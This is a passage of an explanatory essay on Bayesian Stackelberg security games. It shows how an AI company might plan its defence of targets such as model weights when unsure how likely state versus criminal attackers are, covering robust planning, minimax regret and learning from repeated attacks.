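With one attacker type, a computer can find the best plan quickly even for fairly large games. With several types, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations of attacker responses, and the simplest exact method solves a separate problem for each combination. If there are ten targets, each type has ten possible responses, so five types have 100,000 combinations and 20 types have 10^20.

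Korzhyk and colleagues add that no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation in general, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. In *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, Sinha (2026) proves a similar result for games in which the players also dislike uncertainty.

These results describe the worst case, and programs that exploit the structure of security problems run much faster. In a test by Jain and colleagues with ten targets and four attacker types, the simple method took about 86 minutes and theirs took a quarter of a second. An AI company with RAND's five categories and a few dozen possible defences could probably do the computation easily, but would have far more trouble finding the five probabilities it requires.

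### When the estimates fall on both sides

The company in the example now has estimates of 5% to 15% for the state. The 9.1% threshold falls within that range, so the company can't choose a plan from these estimates alone.

The easiest response is sensitivity analysis, in which the company solves the game for several values of *q* and sees where the best plan changes. This shows how much the wrong plan would add to the expected loss, though not which plan to choose. At 5%, covering target 2 when target 1 would be better adds 2.7, and at 15%, the opposite mistake adds 3.9. If those amounts are small compared with the cost of better intelligence, the company can pick either plan without gathering more.

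The company can also keep the whole set of plausible distributions and choose the plan with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. Here the worst case is always the distribution with the most state attacks, so only the upper limit on their probability matters. At that limit, 15%, the expected loss per attack is 13.7 if the company covers target 1 and 9.8 if it covers target 2, so it covers target 2. If the true probability is 5%, this cautious choice has an expected loss of 8.6 per attack, compared with 5.9 for covering target 1.

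Choosing the set also takes judgement. If it is too narrow, the company has the original problem again, and if it is too wide, the company ends up planning for the worst. Data can help with this choice. *Scalable Distributional Robustness in a Class of Non Convex Optimization with Guarantees* (2022) treats a security game in which the defender doesn't know the true distribution of attackers but has observed a sample of them, and uses that sample to solve a robust version of the game. For state attacks on AI companies, though, there may be no observed cases to use.

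Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best plan for the true probability. For the range from 5% to 15%, this means covering target 1 about 45% of the time, which keeps the expected loss within 1.6 of the best achievable. This plan is not the best at either end of the range, which may make it hard to defend, but it avoids both of the larger mistakes.

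Brown and Cox recommended planning for the worst case when the attacker's sources of information are unknown. A defender can also do this instead of assigning a probability to each attacker type. Here it leads to *x* = 0.2, which limits the expected loss to 20 per attack, whichever type attacks. The alternative, *x* = 0.8, could lead to an expected loss of 80.

That protection raises the total expected loss if states are rare. Suppose 99 of 100 attacks come from criminals and one comes from a state. Covering mostly target 1 gives a total expected loss of 278, while the worst-case plan gives 812 because criminals succeed 80% of the time instead of 20%. A company might still prefer the worst-case plan if it could survive any number of criminal attacks but not one successful attack by a state. But then a loss of 100 is probably too low for the state's attack, and raising it would lower the threshold.

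Worst-case planning over types still requires knowing what each type wants. If the state values the targets at 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 4, it will attack target 1 whenever *x* is below 0.25. A company that had chosen 0.2 would then lose 80 per state attack, four times the maximum it had calculated. Choosing 0.25 would have limited the loss to 25. If the company knows nothing about what attackers want, its safest plan is to split its cover equally, which limits the expected loss to 50.

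Sinha lists several methods for handling such errors, including using ranges for the payoffs and planning for attackers who don't choose perfectly. Attackers' attitudes to risk can also affect the defender's plan. In Sinha's experiments with data from a national park, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, so the defender had to move some patrols.

If the company hired a second security team, it could cover both targets all the time and would no longer need a probability for each attacker type. With the best plan for one team, the expected loss per attack is 5.9 if the state's probability is 5% and 9.8 if it is 15%. A second team is worth hiring at any probability in that 5% to 15% range if it costs less than 5.9 per expected attack, and at none of them if it costs more than 9.8. The company may therefore be able to decide whether to hire a second team even if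 the range is too wide to decide where to put one, provided it knows roughly how many attacks to expect.

### Learning from repeated attacks

If attacks are frequent, the defender can estimate the probability of each attacker type from experience. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, show how a defender could start without knowing the probabilities or the attackers' aims. They think it is unreasonable in practice to assume, as is usual, that the defender already knows every type's aims.

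To estimate the probabilities to within an error of *ε*, their method needs a number of attacks proportional to 1/*ε*². Ignoring a constant factor, an error of five percentage points takes 400 attacks and an error of one point takes 10,000. In the example, telling 8% from 10% with about 95% reliability would take roughly 2,500 attacks, and the company would have to identify the attacker correctly every time.

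Bollini and colleagues prove that some games take impractically long to learn if the defender sees only what was attacked, and not which type of attacker did it. With payoffs stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the accumulated loss from poor plans could be around 2^64. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) has more encouraging results for defenders who see only the attackers' actions, in games where only the type distributions are unknown. But when several attackers act at once, the number of combinations of types can become very large. For example, three attackers who could each belong to any of five tiers have 125 possible combinations.

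Researchers measure how much a defender loses while learning by regret, added up over all the attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, study attackers whose number, type and intensity can change arbitrarily. Their method keeps total regret proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Average regret per round therefore falls slowly, to a tenth of its initial scale after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000, and the guarantee is almost useless for a single round.

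Learning what attackers want also means trying plans that may be bad. To discover that the state switches targets at *x* = 0.2, the company would have to set *x* below 0.2 and see which target the state attacks. It would then lose at least 80 on average from each state attack, compared with 20 when *x* is just above 0.2.

Deterrence can bias a defender's estimate of how common each attacker type is, even if the defender detects every attack and identifies every attacker. In one of Pita and colleagues' tests, two checkpoints were enough to deter one attacker type. A defender who estimated the type distribution from actual attacks would conclude that this type didn't exist, and might remove a checkpoint that was keeping it out. Undetected attacks would be a separate source of bias.

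An attacker who expects to return has a reason to mislead the defender at first. A state might imitate a criminal for a while so that the defender leaves the state's real target open. Albert and colleagues study games in which the same attacker returns repeatedly and plans ahead. In pricing, it is well known that a seller can't profit from learning about a patient buyer who does this. They find that security-style games are usually more favourable to the leader, who in security is the defender. In randomly generated games, the probability that the leader can benefit from learning approaches one as the number of possible types grows. They assume that the leader starts with a distribution over types and can commit to a policy for all later rounds, which a company facing an unknown intelligence service may find difficult.

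Learning therefore suits phishing, password guessing and automated scans. A large company may see thousands of these, each does limited harm, and the company can use one month's mistakes to improve its defence the next month. Learning doesn't suit a state's theft of model weights. If each attack has a 1% chance of coming from a state, the first state attack would be the 100th on average. If the company had mostly been covering target 1 until then, that attack would have an 80% chance of success. Even if the company noticed the theft, it would have only one observation to learn from, and it couldn't take back the stolen copy.

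A company can still learn how criminals behave from the frequent attacks it faces, and treat the probability that an attacker is the state as a range whose upper limit comes from intelligence and expert judgement. In the example, it would then only need to know whether that limit is above or below one in 11.
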